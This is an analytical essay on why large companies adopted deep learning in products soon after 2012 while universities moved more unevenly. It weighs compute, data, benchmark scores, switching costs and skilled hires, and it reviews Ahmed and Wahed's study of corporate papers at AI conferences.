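Y_it is the group's number of papers at conference i in year t. δ_it is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 on and 0 otherwise, so θ_it is the effect of the shock. x_it is the size of the conference that year, α_i and η_t account for fixed differences between conferences and between years, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The method's distinctive term is λ_i · f_t, where f_t represents hidden trends across all of computer science, such as a general change in companies' willingness to publish, and λ_i measures how strongly conference i follows them.

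The method estimates shared trends from the 47 unaffected conferences and measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012. It then projects what would have happened at the AI conferences without deep learning. Suppose an AI conference had always gained two papers from large companies for every one that the shared trend added at the other conferences. If the trend added five papers at the others after 2012, the projection for the AI conference would rise by ten. If the actual count rose by 60, the estimated effect of deep learning would be the remaining 50 papers.

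| Group | Estimated change in papers, per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| All companies | 46.6 more |
| 46 large technology companies | 44.5 more |
| All companies except the ten largest technology companies | 19.9 more |
| Large companies outside technology | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 | 40.2 more |
| Universities ranked 51 to 200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | 14.3 fewer |
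| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | 5.6 fewer |

These gains are large, since the average conference had only 23 papers a year from the large technology companies over the whole period. But one paper can count for two groups, and most of the growth came from joint work. Papers by companies alone rose by about 8 per conference, while papers by companies and universities together rose by about 41, of which 26 involved a top-50 university. When Ahmed and Wahed divided each paper among its authors, the gain for large technology companies fell to 22 and the gain for top universities to 18. By this count, universities ranked 51 to 100 and those ranked 101 to 200 each lost about 6 papers. The gain for top universities also depends on the ranking used, and was only 19 papers with the US News list.

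Two checks support the timing. The researchers found no effect when they applied the same method to software-engineering conferences, or when they analyzed AI conferences as if the shock had come in 2009.

Ahmed and Wahed blame unequal access to computing power for the divide. They used a program to compare the abstracts each group wrote for AAAI, a general AI conference, between 2012 and 2018. The large companies used deep learning terms more often, and both they and the top universities mentioned GPUs more. Universities ranked 301 to 500 wrote more about support vector machines, Bayesian methods and the cost of computing. In another test, the number of company papers rose with the amount of computing used in each year's best-known AI models.

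That last test is weak. The measure of computing is the same for every organisation in a given year and rises steeply, so anything else that grew after 2012, such as salaries or the number of free software tools, would fit almost as well. The main design shows that something changed at AI conferences after 2012, but it can't separate the effects of computing, private data and a wave of hiring, which all arrived together. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge two other limits. They looked only at leading conferences, and companies may have published less elsewhere as they moved into AI, which would exaggerate the effect.

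Unequal computing power explains a good deal about who dominated research later, but much less about who moved first. The estimated effect on large technology companies was small from 2012 to 2014 and grew sharply from 2016, reaching about 180 papers per conference in 2019. By the end of 2014, before that growth, Google had already put neural networks into phones and photo search, and university vision researchers had switched to them too. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) dates the gap in model-building even later, with company-only teams training most of the largest models since 2017 and about 81 percent of them in 2022.

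### Data

By 2012 Google held thousands of hours of recordings of people talking to their phones, and users added more every day. Universities could not collect anything comparable, and neural networks improve more with extra examples than the older methods did.

However, the results that persuaded people came from data that other groups could also use. Microsoft's researchers had good results on the company's own voice-search recordings in 2010, but according to *Summary and Future Directions*, their papers drew little attention. Neural networks had failed to beat Gaussian mixtures in the mid-1990s, and other researchers wanted stronger evidence than one company's test on at most 48 hours of speech. They got it in September 2011, when Seide's team published its Switchboard results. Many groups then changed direction, and many companies began using the method in commercial systems. The ImageNet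 results had the same effect in computer vision a year later.

Governments had paid for some of this data. Hinton told Mitchell that neural networks worked early for speech because a DARPA project had already produced millions of examples so that systems could be compared. He also thinks speech is easier, "just vision with either one or two pixels" that change quickly.

Private data mattered more for products. The best evidence is Google's voicemail service, which got neural networks three years after Android phones did, even though the company was using the same kind of method on the same kind of task. Google had too few voicemails that it was allowed to transcribe. The best evidence against this explanation is advertising. Search companies had enormous records of what people clicked on, yet their ad systems were among the slowest to change.

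### A number that could justify the switch

In 2012, nobody could prove that a deep network would work or explain exactly why one did. But a team could justify using one by showing that it had a lower error rate, which a manager who knew nothing about neural networks could understand.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this way of settling arguments to the late 1980s, when AI had disappointed its funders and the American government began to ask for measurable progress on shared tasks. Most sciences take years to judge a new idea, through peer review and citation, and weigh several qualities, such as whether it explains anything. AI researchers came to judge ideas by accuracy on a test, which gives an immediate result. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning then took over because it benefited more than its rivals from large datasets and faster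 chips, not because of any major intellectual advance. AlexNet's own experiments support this view, since the network would probably have won without most of its refinements.

In 2009 Brian Kingsbury of IBM trained a neural network for speech by scoring it on whole sentences, where ordinary training scores each hundredth of a second of sound separately. According to *Summary and Future Directions*, this cut the error rate from 34.0 to 27.7 percent. The result was still worse than a good Gaussian mixture system, so few people took notice. In 2012 Kingsbury and colleagues applied the same technique to a deep network on Switchboard and lowered the error rate from 16.1 to 13.3 percent. The best older system, which made several passes and adapted to each speaker, had an error rate of 14.5 percent. According to the textbook, companies then had no reason to keep Gaussian mixtures. The training idea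 was largely the same in both years, and people took it up when it beat the method they were already using.

Measured gains explain the speed of a switch but not why companies moved first, since university researchers read the same scores. In vision, university researchers acted on them within a year. Judging by scores could also hold neural networks back, as it did in language research after DARPA began to want a better score every year. Senior language researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that the agency had previously given out "patient money" with no required results.

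The choice of benchmark matters too. Dotan and Milli describe two methods, one that scores better with little data and another that scores better with a lot, so the size of the benchmark determines which one wins. Moving from Caltech 101 to ImageNet therefore favoured neural networks. They have a point, and a researcher with three hundred medical scans could easily have drawn the wrong lesson from ImageNet. Google could not have been misled much, because it had ten million labelled photographs and ImageNet resembled its own task. This may be the one way in which benchmarks helped companies more than university researchers.

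After a switch to deep learning, the same benchmark scores made it hard to go back. Koch and Peterson found that support vector machines, Bayesian networks and other rivals faded quickly after about 2014. Part of their explanation is that when top publications require a record score, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods" (quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

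### One part or the whole system

Speech companies could replace the acoustic model and keep everything else, including the search software they had invested heavily in. The remaining difficulty was the computation needed to run the network. Microsoft's *Deep Neural Network for Automatic Speech Recognition*, the summary of a talk, lists as its first problem how to switch without users noticing any extra delay.

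This explanation fits speech well but vision badly. Vision researchers had far more to give up, yet most of those who competed switched within two years. This may be because a research group has no live service to break. A vision group whose new program failed lost some months of work, while a company whose new ad-ranking system failed lost money that day. The company would also have to retrain the new system and run it alongside everything that depended on the old one. These risks and the extra work probably slowed companies more than the loss of expertise slowed scientists.

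### What universities rewarded

Universities had many reasons to ignore neural networks. LeCun recalled that in the mid-1980s the few people working on them removed words like "neural" and "learning" from their papers to get past reviewers. MIT Technology Review reported that he called reviewers "clueless" and "negatively biased" in his 2012 complaint about the rejected vision paper. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, researchers widely thought that deep networks lacked theoretical elegance. A professor who changed direction would also have had to give up years of expertise and apply for grants without any results to show.

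But companies had made much the same choice. The support vector machine, which researchers preferred partly for its mathematics, quickly became a cornerstone of systems at Google, Amazon and LinkedIn. Company researchers had also built expertise in older methods. Vanhoucke's slide about tricks for repairing the flaws of Gaussian mixtures listed one as "my thesis...sigh". He commented "Good riddance!" on speaker adaptation, which speech groups had spent years perfecting.

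University incentives also lost their influence once the evidence changed. LeCun, who watched the audience at AlexNet's presentation, told MIT Technology Review that "a lot of senior people in the community just flipped". If fear of reviewers and attachment to old work had been the main obstacles, they should have taken more than a year to give way. These incentives better explain why so few people worked on neural networks before 2012, which mattered because it left companies with a very small pool to hire from.

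### People who knew how

In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the name "absorptive capacity" to a company's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows. Research inside a company therefore produces its own findings and also enables the staff to understand other people's.

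The idea fits the speech companies closely. Microsoft, IBM and Google all had speech researchers who could test a surprising result on their own data, as Microsoft did when it compared the Toronto network with Li Deng's rival model. The interns then brought knowledge that the papers left out. Ahmed and Wahed argue that why deep learning works is still not well understood, so much of the skill is unwritten and moves only when people change jobs. They cite a count of 180 professors whom companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

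Facebook lacked such a group. It hired LeCun at the end of 2013, and he pushed it to set up a second team, Applied Machine Learning, to carry research into products, an arrangement he had seen work at AT&T. LeCun said in Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* that so many product groups wanted the team's software that the team drifted away from the researchers, and Facebook had to reorganise again. Ideas went back and forth "really quickly" in computer vision, where the company had obvious uses for them, while work without an obvious product might go on for a few years before that happened.

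AT&T and Google's advertising business are both problems for this explanation. AT&T had a great deal of absorptive capacity for neural networks, since it employed LeCun and sold machines based on his work. But on the day LeCun's team celebrated the launch of the cheque-reading machines, AT&T announced that it was splitting into three companies, and it later told him to work on other things. Google had Hinton, Dean and hundreds of capable engineers by 2013, but much of its ad ranking still changed slowly. Skilled people seem to have been necessary for an early launch but not sufficient.

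It is hard to say how much of the companies' later success came simply from hiring. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) cites a study in which scientists who moved from universities to companies had a surge in citations at first. This suggests companies gave them something useful, perhaps more computing or more colleagues. But companies try to hire people whose work is about to become important, so these scientists' citations might have risen anyway.

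### One method for everything

Hinton told Mitchell that after neural networks had worked for speech and then for vision, the big companies "realized it was sort of universal". Speech and photographs have little in common, so a method that worked for both was likely to work for other things. The timing supports Hinton's explanation. Companies offered internships in 2010 because of the speech result, and the vision result brought offers to buy his whole group within weeks.

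Imitation of earlier successes explains the auction, the new laboratories and the growth in the number of projects at Google. It can't explain the first launches, because speech had no earlier success to copy. University researchers could also see that the method worked for speech and vision, yet most papers at NIPS at the end of 2015 were still about something else. One possible reason is that a company can pay for fifty projects and expect ten to work, while a doctoral student has to choose one.

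The companies were also guessing in 2012 when they inferred from two successes that deep learning would work on other problems, although they turned out to be right. Dotan and Milli note that researchers who commit to a method tend to take one great success as proof that more effort will make it succeed elsewhere. In the summer of 2016, Work interviewed 12 researchers from universities and companies for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016). One compared the fashion for neural networks to finding a hammer and hitting everything with it, and added, "But most things are not nails". Hinton admits that in 2012 neither the companies nor his own group really expected the method to work for language.

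### Six cases side by side

The dates below are launches for companies and uptake for university fields.

| Case | First strong result, then switch | Computing | Data | Measured gain | Cost of switching | University incentives against | Skilled people | Earlier success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech products | 2009, then mid-2012 | Enough | Plenty | Large | Low | No | Yes | No |
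| Photo search | October 2012, then May 2013 | Enough | Plenty | Large | Low | No | Yes, newly hired | Speech |
| Ranking of ads and apps | No clear starting point, about 2013 to 2018 | Tight, with milliseconds per prediction | Plenty | Small | High | No | Yes | Speech and vision |
| Translation | September 2014, then September 2016 | Tight until Google made its own chips | Plenty | Large by 2016 | High | No | Yes | Speech and vision |
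| University vision research | October 2012, then 2013 to 2014 | Enough | Public | Large | High | Yes | Few at first | Speech, though few noticed |
| University language research | 2011, then 2015 to 2017 | Enough | Public | Small until about 2014 | Fairly high | Yes | Few at first | Speech and vision |

The size of the measured gain is the only factor that fits all six cases. Companies switched within seven months to about two and a half years when a neural network clearly beat the old method on a test that people trusted. When the gain was small, the switch took four years or more, or happened in stages.

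Every case required computing power and data, but the ad systems had the most data and still changed slowly. Ease of switching fits speech and photo search, but not university vision, where people gave up the most and still moved quickly. It only partly fits translation, since Google replaced the entire system two years after the first strong result, slightly faster than it had replaced one part of its speech system. University incentives can't explain why the two university fields differed. Advertising had skilled people and earlier successes elsewhere to draw on, but neither sped up the change.

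Six cases can rule out explanations more easily than they can confirm one, especially when the outcomes are already known. The size of the gain also depends partly on the other factors. Google's translation network beat the old system by a wide margin because strong researchers had spent two years on it with a great deal of computing power. A small gain in 2013 may sometimes mean only that few people had worked on the problem yet.

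Companies naturally led universities in putting deep learning into products, because only companies had products to launch. Judging by the table, some companies probably launched so soon after the research because deep learning greatly improved a product that a few newly arrived experts could change without rebuilding much else.

### Companies that said no

Companies also missed opportunities. Nvidia refused Hinton a free card in 2009. This was hardly a strategic decision, but Hinton says the company understood what its chips could do for machine learning only in 2012. Years later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a talk in Toronto and credited the city with convincing Nvidia in 2012. Hinton pointed out that he had told the company in 2009.

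Earlier enthusiasm for AI had also made companies careful. In the 1980s, nearly every large American company reportedly had its own AI group and was using or investigating expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists. Those companies had moved early too, but the method mostly disappointed them. By the 1990s, managers associated AI with hype, and people selling AI tools had to stop calling them AI.

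Few failed attempts leave a public record, which makes companies look quicker than they were. Companies announced successful launches in blog posts and often in conference papers, but a team that tried a neural network in 2011, found it too slow and went back to the old system had no reason to tell anybody. If ten companies had tried neural networks for speech and three had launched within a year, the public record would show three quick adopters and no failures. Companies kept some successes quiet as well. Microsoft sped up its speech network with much the same techniques as Google, and slightly earlier, but never published the work. Mansfield's surveys have a similar gap, because he asked executives about products that had reached the market. University failures are easier to find, since the ImageNet contest published the losing scores as well as the winning ones.

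One failed transfer is on record because Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, described it on a podcast. In the early 1980s he worked at a psychology research unit in Cambridge that had a contract with British Telecom. The company's engineers monitored the load on the telephone network on a wall about twenty feet high, covered in flaps that turned over to show numbers. Hinton worked out how to fit the same information on one workstation screen, which would have been cheaper and easier to update. The company praised his report but kept the wall, because visiting politicians liked it and the managers were afraid of losing their funding without it.
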